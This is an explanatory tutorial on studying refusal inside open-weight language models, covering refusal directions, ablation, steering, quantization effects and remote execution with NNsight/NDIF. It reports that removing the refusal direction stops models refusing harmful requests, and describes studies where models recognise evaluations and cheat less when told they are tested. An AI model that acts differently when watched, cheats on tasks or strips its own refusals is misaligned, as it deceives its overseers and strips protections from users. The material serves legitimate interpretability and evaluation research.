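# Studying Refusal in a Small Language Model on a Laptop and in a Full-Size Model by Remote Execution

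## Refusal inside a language model and the two ways to study it

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and nearly all of them decline some requests. For example, an assistant asked to help poison a neighbour's dog will probably apologise and give no instructions. Researchers call this refusal. It usually results from deliberate training, and it is one of the main safeguards against people misusing a capable model.

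A researcher who sees only a model's responses can do little more than count refusals. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the researcher can also read the numbers the network computes as it produces a refusal, change some of them, and run the model again to see whether it still refuses. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability. A researcher can do it on a laptop with a small model of roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, or remotely with a full-size model of 70 billion parameters or more that runs on someone else's machines.

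### Layers, attention heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studies refusal in OLMo 2 1B, a small model with 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers each.

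A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes weights over the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. The MLP block works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Researchers often trace the recall of facts to these blocks.

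Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, write the computation in layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLP blocks have added up to that point, which is why it makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

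The intermediate numbers a model computes are called activations. They vary with the text, while the parameters stay fixed after training. The residual stream is a vector, and some concepts seem to correspond to a direction in its space. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds only in some settings, but it works surprisingly well for refusal. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

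### How a chat model comes to refuse

Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a model to continue text from a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which has not been specifically trained to refuse requests. Refusal comes mostly from the next stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations, including harmful requests paired with polite refusals. In preference optimisation, they train it to prefer the better of two replies to the same request.

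*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) started from base models and measured how training changed their refusals. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of the harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT test, some of them disguised to slip past safety training. Compliance was 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after a form of preference optimisation. But the trained models also refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are worded to look dangerous. The base model refused 6.0% of these, the fine-tuned model 59.6% and the preference-optimised model 34.4%.

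Training on refusals alone fails even faster. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that three of five models refused more than 80% of harmless requests within ten training steps, and the other two did so by step 30. Mixing in examples of helpful answers restored selectivity. Models trained on the chosen mixtures refused about 90 to 93% of harmful prompts and 14.0 to 22.6% of harmless ones. A usable chat model therefore has to learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and experimenters look for the internal trace of that distinction.

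Labunets offers a partial explanation for why the trace is as simple as one direction. Refusals in training data tend to begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", so training on each harmful prompt, whatever its topic, pushes the activations towards producing the same first token. In OLMo 2 1B, the changes that these training steps cause partly align with the refusal direction.

### Changing activations to test what they do

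An activation that differs between refused and answered requests might cause the refusal or be a by-product of it, and only an intervention can show which.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. If $M$ is some measure of the output, say how much more probable a refusal is than an answer, then the effect of a component $S$ on input $x$ is

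$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde h_S$ the activation that the experimenter puts in. For example, one might run a model on a request for a bread recipe, insert the layer-10 activation from a request for a bomb recipe, and see whether the reply now starts with a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in this way, first on whole layers and then on single heads and MLP blocks inside the five layers that mattered most.

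Directional ablation is more selective. It removes only the component of an activation along one unit vector $\hat r$, so $h$ becomes $h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$. If a model normally refuses 95 of 100 harmful test requests but refuses only 10 with the direction removed, most of its refusals depended on that direction. Steering instead adds a direction $v$ with some strength $\alpha$, giving $h + \alpha v$. If adding the refusal direction makes a model decline to explain how to water a fern, the direction is enough to produce refusal even when the request is harmless.

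Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that stopped it from refusing harmful instructions when removed and made it refuse harmless ones when added. They called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. That claim describes the effects of an intervention, and Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which controls refusal need not be the only way the model represents it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this point, finding that separate directions for 11 sets of refusals were geometrically distinct and that refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same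 trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

Finding a direction explains little about how the model computes it. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is sufficient for a given behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with the standard example, a circuit of two attention heads. At each token, the first head records the previous token. The second uses that record to find what followed the current token when it last appeared, so a model that has read the name "Dursley" once can complete it from its first letter. Most circuit methods explain the choice of a single output token. They suit refusal better than most behaviours because a refusal is usually recognisable from its first words.

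Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers when activations from a contrasting run replace everything outside it. If the full model favours refusal by a margin of 10, the fully overwritten model by 2 and the circuit alone by 8, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. Scores can fall below zero or exceed 100%, which makes some of them hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues say the typical circuit explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour, so a published circuit generally leaves something out.

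### Working on a laptop and working remotely

All of these experiments require holding the model's parameters in memory and running the researcher's code between its layers. A laptop is enough for a small model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used a 2022 Mac laptop to examine Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size and 16 checkpoints per run.

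Memory limits the size of model a researcher can study on a laptop. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model of 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes and one of 70 billion takes 140. A model of 530 billion fills about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory spread over several machines, and the experiment's code has to handle a model split across them. With remote execution, the researcher sends code to machines run by someone else that already hold the model, and gets back only the results requested. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library and a shared service for this purpose. An ordinary commercial interface won't work because it returns text but not activations. Closed models such as Claude and GPT-4 can't be studied this way on the service or on a laptop, so "full-size" here always means a large open-weight model.

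Most researchers have studied small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability, dropped those without experiments on open-weight transformers and those from before 2019, and looked up the largest model in each of the remaining 184 papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score under 40% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing earns 25%. The median open-weight model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied. By 2024 the ratio was 10.3. The sample comes from a single bibliography, some of the MMLU scores are estimates from model size, and the team was arguing for a remote service, but these problems would have to be severe to account for a tenfold gap.

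That was the position in 2024, and later counts cover related but different questions. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) covers all of science and finds that nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had under 1 billion parameters. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews work on syntax and finds that four models from 2018 and 2019 account for 62% of the results. In *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings from papers at one machine-learning conference, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families appear most often, but the catalogue does not sort them by size. The MMLU threshold is also out of date, because open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters now score far above 40%. A recent paper could therefore meet it without providing direct evidence about a model ten times larger.

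### What it means for a finding to transfer

Each result from the small model on the laptop therefore raises the question of how far it applies to the large one. Rai and colleagues explain that if models share their internal features and circuits, work on small models carries over to large ones, and if they do not, each model needs its own investigation. But "share" is vague. Trott proposes several ways in which circuits in two different models could be the same, including that they perform the same function, sit in similar places, or appear at the same point in training. For refusal, four levels are worth distinguishing.

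- Outward behaviour: both models refuse the same requests and answer the same requests.
- Algorithm: both arrive at a refusal by the same steps, whatever parts carry the steps out.
- Kinds of component: the same kinds of part do the work, for instance attention heads in both models.
- Relative position: the work happens at the same fraction of the network's depth, so that layer 8 of 16 corresponds to layer 40 of 80.

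Two models can give the same refusals on a test but produce them differently. Suppose a small model with 20 layers and a large one with 80 each refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests and answer 97 of 100 harmless ones, and they agree on every item. In the small model, an attention head in layer 4 detects alarming phrases such as "break into" and carries that information to the last token, where it raises the probability of "I can't". In the large model, MLP blocks around layer 50 combine the object of the request with its likely purpose and respond to the harm that would follow. The models differ in algorithm (matching phrases or weighing consequences), in component, and in position (20% or 63% of the depth). A researcher who searched the large model for a phrase-matching head a fifth of the way up would not find one. The models also disagree on some requests outside the test. When asked how to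 break into acting, the small model refuses and the large one gives advice.

Real models of the same size can comply with harmful prompts at similar rates but differ internally. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-8B on plain refusals and another on refusals preceded by written reasoning. On 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, the two versions complied at nearly the same rate, 35.3% and 36.6%. The refusal direction was strongest between layers 22 and 30 in the first version, but strengthened gradually through the network in the second. The first version also refused 62.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the second refused 24.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant component was an attention head after plain fine-tuning and an MLP block after training with reasoning. A small and a full-size model may well differ in training recipe as well as size, so a mismatch between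 them is not necessarily an effect of scale.

There is still little evidence about which levels tend to hold across models. Barez and colleagues judge that models converge on similar algorithms more reliably than on similar internal representations. Trott's own test covered attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, which are much simpler than refusal. These heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training in all four model sizes. Their position was less consistent and varied even between models that differed only in the random seed.

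## Choosing the small model and the full-size model

Comparing a small model with a full-size one is most useful for studying the effect of size when the two differ in little else, but few pairs come close to that. Memory limits which models a researcher can run. Among those, the choice depends on how the developer made each model and whether both show the behaviour being studied.

### Memory

A model's parameters take up $Nb/8$ gigabytes, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $b$ is the number of bits used to store each one. Developers usually release models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its parameters at lower precision. For example, 4-bit quantization rounds each parameter to one of sixteen values.

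A 4-bit model takes slightly more than 4 bits per weight. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) gives 4.50 bits for a common format that rounds weights in groups of 64. Each group has its own 16-bit scale and 16-bit offset, which together add half a bit per weight. The 8-bit version takes 8.50 bits for the same reason.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits, with scales | 4 bits, weights alone | 4 bits, with scales |
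|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 1.6 GB | 0.75 GB | 0.8 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8.5 GB | 4 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 74 GB | 35 GB | 39 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 430 GB | 203 GB | 228 GB |

A laptop with 16 GB of memory can't run an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, because the weights alone would take all 16 GB and leave no room for the operating system and the experiment. It can hold the same model at 8 bits, or a 3-billion-parameter model at full precision. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped lab at about 70 billion parameters, on graphics processors with 80 GB each. At 16 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model needs two of these processors, and Llama 3.1 405B needs eleven, more than the eight in a typical server.

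Stored activations take additional space. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so saving the stream after every layer takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 MB per token. For 512 prompts of 100 tokens each, the total is 13 GB, nearly as much as the model itself. The 70B version has 80 layers and a stream of 8,192 numbers, so the same prompts would take 67 GB. Computing a refusal direction requires only one token position per prompt, and saving only that position reduces the totals to 0.13 GB and 0.67 GB.

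Some methods also need gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal number changed slightly. To compute them, the software has to keep most of the intermediate results until it has worked back through the layers. In the 8B model, these results take up roughly 5 MB per token, so a batch of 32 prompts of 100 tokens adds about 16 GB. Gradients for the parameters would add another 16 GB, since there is one for each weight. An experiment that only studies activations doesn't need parameter gradients, so the researcher should switch them off.

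### What quantization does to refusal

With 4-bit weights, a laptop otherwise limited to a 3-billion-parameter model can run one with 8 billion. But the 4-bit copy might not refuse the same requests as the original.

Kaya tested this on three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, comparing each 4-bit copy with its 16-bit original on the same prompts. In one setting, the models received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already in place. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to comply 24.2% of the time, against 18.0% for the original, according to an automated judge. The rise was larger but less certain when measured with human labels, at 19.4 points. The other two models showed no significant change.

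In the second setting, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past safety training) and began their replies themselves. Here Llama-3.2-3B changed, and in the opposite direction. The original complied with 45.0% of the prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so the drop was not due to better judgement.

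Kaya tested whether any error of that size would have had the same effect by adding random errors as large as the rounding error, and by shuffling the real error among the weights. These changes shifted the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. By contrast, reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated shift, and scaling it changed behaviour almost in proportion. At half strength, the real error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points while leaving the model's predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged, so a general quality check would probably have missed it.

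The quantization method therefore matters as well as the number of bits, and a paper that reports only "4-bit" omits information its readers need. AWQ, another 4-bit method, reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on laptops, shifted neither. Kaya cites an audit with a similar pattern, in which some methods changed refusal by up to 57 points but no Q4_K_M copy changed it by more than 3.

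The effect on activations is less clear. According to earlier work that Kaya cites, 8-bit and AWQ quantization barely change the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the original and quantized versions. But activations can shift along a direction even when the direction itself stays the same. Kaya found these shifts in both models whose behaviour changed, and also in copies whose behaviour did not. So neither an intact direction nor a shift along it is enough to predict whether a copy will refuse differently.

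At 8 bits, none of the three models' rates changed significantly, though in the prefilled setting the judge's verdict still flipped on 3.0 to 10.1% of individual prompts. On present evidence, an 8-bit copy is a reasonable substitute for the original model when measuring how often it refuses, but a poor one when determining whether it refuses a particular request. A researcher who relies on a 4-bit copy should rerun at least part of the experiment on the original.

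The same caution applies to the full-size model, which its host may have quantized to save money. If the laptop runs the small model at 16 bits and the remote machine runs the large one at 4, a difference between the models could come from the rounding. Quantizing the small model in the same way is a useful check, but it doesn't establish how rounding affects the large one. Kaya's three models each responded differently to quantization, and a 70-billion-parameter model may not respond like any of them.

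### Matching the two models

The obvious choice is a pair of models from the same family. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share a tokenizer and chat template and have similar training recipes. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so it is more useful to a researcher whose laptop can hold only a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But a shared family name guarantees little about how similar two models are, so four things need checking.

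The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, matters because many experiments depend on token positions. In activation patching, a harmful prompt and the harmless prompt paired with it should have the same number of tokens, so that each activation in one has a counterpart in the other. A pair that matches under one tokenizer may differ in length by a token under another, and the researcher has to write new prompts for the second model. The first token of a refusal can also differ between tokenizers.

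The chat template is the text that surrounds a user's message and marks where the reply begins. It deserves more care than it usually gets, because researchers often read the refusal direction from the template's tokens just after the request. Templates can also change without anyone editing the prompt. For example, Llama's template inserts a date, which Kaya had to hold constant so that runs would be comparable.

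Post-training is harder to match because developers rarely describe it in full. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on 8-billion-parameter models showed that changing the recipe alone can shift the largest contribution to refusal from an attention head to an MLP block. Llama 3.1 70B is therefore a safer match for Llama 3.1 8B than Llama 3.3 70B, which is a better chat model because of its newer post-training. Even the Llama 3.1 pair isn't a perfectly controlled comparison, since Meta used the 405B model to improve the post-training of the smaller ones.

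Finally, the two models should have the same kinds of parts. In Llama 2, the 70B model shares some attention computations between heads and the 7B model does not, which complicates any comparison of single heads. The mismatch is larger in Qwen3, from 2025. Its largest model has 235 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 128 alternative MLP blocks and uses eight of them for any given token. The small Qwen3 models have one MLP block per layer that processes every token, so a finding that "the MLP block in layer 20 drives refusal" has no exact equivalent in the large model. Qwen3's largest model without experts has only 32 billion parameters, so the family has no full-size model with the same design as the small ones.

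### Small siblings made from larger models

Developers often make the small models in a family by pruning, which removes parts of a trained model, or by distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's predictions. A family is therefore not always the same model trained at several sizes.

Meta used pruning and distillation to make the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. It removed parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then continued training the result with the predictions of the 8B and 70B models as targets. These predictions give a probability for every possible next token, whereas the usual pretraining target is only the token that actually came next. Meta then gave the small models their own post-training as chat assistants.

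If Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B use similar attention heads to refuse, the 3B model may have inherited them, because Meta made it by pruning the 8B model. If Meta had trained the two separately, the similarity would suggest that models of different sizes arrive at the same solution. The 70B model contributed predictions but no parameters. Distillation pushes the 3B model towards the 70B model's outputs, so the two may behave alike even if their internal steps differ.

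Pruning also makes it harder to compare layers by depth. The 8B model has 32 layers, the 3B model 28 and the 1B model 16. Layer 8 of the 1B model may not correspond to layer 16 of the 8B model, because there is no reason to assume that Meta removed layers evenly. Even if it did, the later training could have moved functions to different layers.

Qwen3 follows a newer version of the practice. Alibaba put the 235- and 32-billion-parameter models through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Most of the smaller models instead learned first from answers written by a larger model, and then by matching the larger model's probabilities on their own answers. A small Qwen3 model may therefore have learned to refuse requests by imitating a larger model that learned to refuse through reinforcement learning.

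The smaller related models are still usable. Llama 3.2 3B is convenient, and its refusals are as real as any other model's. But if memory allows, Llama 3.1 8B is the better model to pair with the 70B model. The Llama result in Kaya's study comes from the pruned and distilled 3B model, so it is weak evidence about how Llama 3.1 8B would respond to rounding.

### Whether the small model shows the behaviour at all

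The small model must also show the behavior under study. For refusal this is rarely a problem, because even small chat models have usually been trained to refuse, but a short trial is still worthwhile. If a model refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests and 60 of 100 harmless ones, comparing the two sets will partly show how it handles harmless requests that it misclassifies as harmful. The trial should test the specific kind of refusal being studied. A 1.5-billion-parameter model may refuse to explain how to make a bomb but answer several innocent-looking questions that together serve a harmful purpose.

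Other behaviours can be absent even from a very large open model. In 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported an experiment on what he called introspective awareness. He added a vector for a concept to a model's residual stream and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. To pass, the model had to say that it did, name the concept, do both at once (before its own text could give the concept away) and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Other Claude models did worse, and base models never passed.

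An independent researcher then tried the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, the nearest open equivalent in size. The researcher tested two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths and with two versions of the surrounding prompt. Each combination had 20 trials, for a total of 400, and there were 80 control trials with nothing injected. The researcher injected the concepts at layer 84 of 126, about two-thirds of the way through the model and close to where Lindsey's injections had worked.

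Llama passed none of the 400 trials and raised no false alarms in the 80 controls. At low strengths it wrote sensibly but never mentioned the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. Claude could write sensibly and name the concept at strengths in between. Llama did not seem to have such a range, even when the researcher tried finer steps of strength and three other layers.

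Twenty trials per combination is not many, but if the true pass rate in any one combination had been 20%, the chance of seeing no passes there would have been only about 1%. The set-up raises more serious doubts. Two concepts may have been too few, and the injection code was not Anthropic's. The researcher had also quantized the model to 8 bits, because at 16 bits it would not have fitted on eight rented processors. Kaya's 8-bit results offer some reassurance about refusal rates in small models, but they can't rule out that quantization affected something as delicate as this.

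The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training, perhaps together with scale. The two are hard to separate because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models. Other groups have found weaker signs of the ability in open models. For example, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but not identify it. Someone could probably study that weaker ability in an open model, but no open model of any size is currently known to have the full ability that Lindsey described.

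A model's ability to recognise a test is more pressing because it could affect refusal directly. Many harmful-request benchmarks are public and have a recognisable style. If a model refuses more when it suspects a test, its measured refusal rate will be too high.

The strongest recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI discusses its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, and Anthropic's own audit used interpretability tools to look for cases where recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect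 of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit found such cases in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32 to 36% for three other recent Claude models. It criticises Anthropic for not estimating how, or by how much, the model's behaviour changed as a result.

A small experiment suggests that the change can be large and sudden. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1, the previous version. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But if the difference is real, a researcher who had used Fable 5.1 as a stand-in for Fable 5.2 would have missed the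 behaviour almost entirely.

Researchers disagree about whether small open models are useful for studying evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covered 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and argued that models' awareness of being tested grows regularly with size. If so, measurements on small models could predict results for larger ones. However, the study left out the Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models in three families, including Qwen 2.5, and did not find this regular growth. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a prompt belongs to a test. Within Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe was sometimes less accurate in a larger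 model than in a smaller one.

The signal appeared in the small models, so they are of some use here. But it peaked in later layers in the small models and earlier layers in the large ones, so a researcher who looked at the same relative depth in both would have searched the wrong place. The study also found that a signal in the activations did not reliably accompany a change in behaviour. A probe that works on a laptop-sized model therefore doesn't establish that the model behaves differently under test, which someone worried about inflated refusal rates would need to know.

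### What "full-size" leaves out

The clearest examples of introspection and test recognition come from Claude models. These models are closed, as are the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. Llama 3.1 405B allows a study of refusal in a large model, but not in the systems most people use.

Outsiders test closed models, usually without access to their internals. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release using an ordinary programming interface and some further information from Anthropic.

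OpenAI has begun to offer outside researchers more access. On 16 November 2026, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these organisations may use model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Goodfire's assignment is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's staff, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

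The other assignments concern how the models behave and whether OpenAI's tests would catch bad behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit with access to a handful of models and their unedited written reasoning. Its list of permitted materials does not mention activations. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to an employee's access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than what he had promised.

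The terms on publication matter as much as those on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights, but cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of these teams found a refusal direction in an unreleased model, it might not be allowed to publish the finding, and even if it were, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the measurement. Anyone with access to 810 GB of memory, whether their own or shared by someone else, can repeat a measurement on Llama 3.1 405B.

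## How remote execution on a full-size model works

Few research groups own 810 GB of graphics memory, so most have to borrow it. A team at Northeastern University in Boston runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open-weight models loaded on a supercomputer and lets researchers experiment on the models' internals for free. Researchers write the experiments with the same team's NNsight library, which extends PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks.

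NNsight also works on a laptop without NDIF. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers can develop a method locally on a small model and then run the same code on a large one. In practice they have to change a few lines.

### Reading one activation

Suppose a researcher wants the residual stream halfway through the model, at the last token of a request. With version 0.8.4 of NNsight, from 23 November 2026, the code for Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop and Llama 3.1 70B on NDIF looks like this:

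```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

prompt = "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?"

# Small model, on the laptop
small = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct", dispatch=True)
with small.trace(prompt):
    h_small = small.model.layers[15].output[:, -1].save()

# Full-size model, on NDIF
CONFIG.set_default_api_key("YOUR_NDIF_KEY")
large = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct")
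with large.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    h_large = large.model.layers[39].output[:, -1].save()
```

Each `trace` block covers one forward pass, in which the prompt goes through the layers once. Layer indices start at zero, so `layers[15]` is the sixteenth of 32 layers and `layers[39]` is the fortieth of 80. `[:, -1]` selects the last token, and `.save()` keeps the value after the block ends. A real experiment on refusal would also wrap the question in the model's chat template.

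The setting `dispatch=True` loads the small model's weights into the laptop's memory. For the large model, the laptop downloads only the configuration file. NNsight uses this file to build a skeleton that has the name and shape of every part but no weights, which lets the researcher refer to `layers[39]`.

Model families use different names for their parts. Llama keeps its layers under `model.layers` and GPT-2 under `transformer.h`, so code written for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (2025), which is built on NNsight, provides one set of names for many families and still runs the exact implementation from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. TransformerLens, an older library for local work, converts the weights into its own standard format. A researcher who uses TransformerLens on the laptop and NNsight remotely may therefore see small differences caused by the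 software.

### From the laptop to the server and back

In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight records the operations in the `trace` block as Python reads them, but does not run them yet. It stores them in an intervention graph, which lists the experiment's steps and where they connect to the model.

The model's own computation is also a graph, with a set of values $V$ and a set of operations $A$. The experiment adds its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two kinds of connection join the graphs:

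$$\text{getters} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters} \subseteq V' \times A.$$

A getter passes a value from the model to the experiment, and a setter passes a value from the experiment back into the model. The code above has only a getter because it reads an activation without changing anything.

Activation patching needs both a getter and a setter. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B processes two prompts together, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Louvre. A getter takes the activation at the last token of "Colosseum" from an early layer, and a setter puts it in place of the activation at the last token of "Louvre". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

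The combined graph must contain no loops. An experiment can't use the output of layer 40 to change layer 10 in the same pass, because the output of layer 40 already depends on layer 10. To make that change, the experiment has to run the model twice.

At the end of the block, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. The server queues the request, then passes it to the loaded copy of the right model. A large model is spread over several GPUs (graphics processors), each holding one slice, or shard, of the weights. The first shard receives the graph and sends it to the others, and the forward pass starts once they all have it.

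Activations may also be split across GPUs. When the pass reaches a layer that the experiment reads or changes, NDIF gathers the pieces into a whole tensor (an array of numbers), runs the researcher's operations on it and splits the result up again. The researcher can therefore write the code as if the whole model were on one GPU. NDIF deletes intermediate values as soon as no later step uses them, unless the researcher has marked them with `.save()`. The first shard collects the saved values, and the laptop downloads them when the server notifies it. In the example, the laptop downloads about 16 KB, while the model occupies 140 GB.

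Researchers share one loaded model, and their requests run one after another. An intervention lasts only for the pass it belongs to, and code that works with the parameters gets a copy of them, so one user's ablation can't affect the next user's results.

### Dry runs and sessions

A mistake in a remote experiment can waste more time than one on a laptop, because the request may wait in the queue before it fails. NNsight can first test the experiment locally with placeholder tensors, which have a shape and a data type but no values. In the current version, `scan()` does this.

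Suppose a researcher computes a refusal direction in the 8B model and mistakenly tries to add it to the 70B model's residual stream. The direction has 4,096 numbers and the stream has 8,192, so the rehearsal fails at once. The paper's sample code for training a probe on Llama 3.1 405B contains the same kind of error. It sets up the probe for vectors of 4,096 numbers, but that model's residual stream has 16,384. A rehearsal checks only shapes and types, so it won't reveal that the researcher has read the wrong token or subtracted the two averages in the wrong order.

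Many experiments need several passes through the model. For example, computing a refusal direction takes passes over harmful and harmless prompts, and testing it by steering takes another. If each pass were a separate request, the laptop would download the activations, then upload the direction computed from them. A session sends all the passes as one request and keeps the intermediate values on the server. The researcher could then save only the final probability of a refusal for each prompt.

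Sessions also make training possible. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code that trains a small add-on to the last MLP block of Llama 3.1 70B. The server creates the new parameters, updates them over many passes and sends back only their final values.

### What has changed since the paper

NNsight now runs experiments somewhat differently, according to the April 2026 version of its developers' guide for AI coding agents. It takes the code out of the `trace` block, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code reads a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it. Getters and setters are still a good description of what an experiment does, but the code now handles actual values instead of recording operations for later.

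This makes some experiments easier to write. An ordinary `if` statement can depend on an activation, so a researcher could add a direction only to prompts whose activations fall below some threshold. The researcher can also print a value in the middle of a pass.

But the order of the code now matters. A researcher who asks for layer 5 and then layer 2 gets an error or a program that hangs, because the model has already passed layer 2. Code that uses gradients must request them in the reverse order. If the researcher sets no upper limit on a loop over generated tokens, the code after the loop never runs, including any code that calculates the refusal score. NNsight issues only a warning when this happens.

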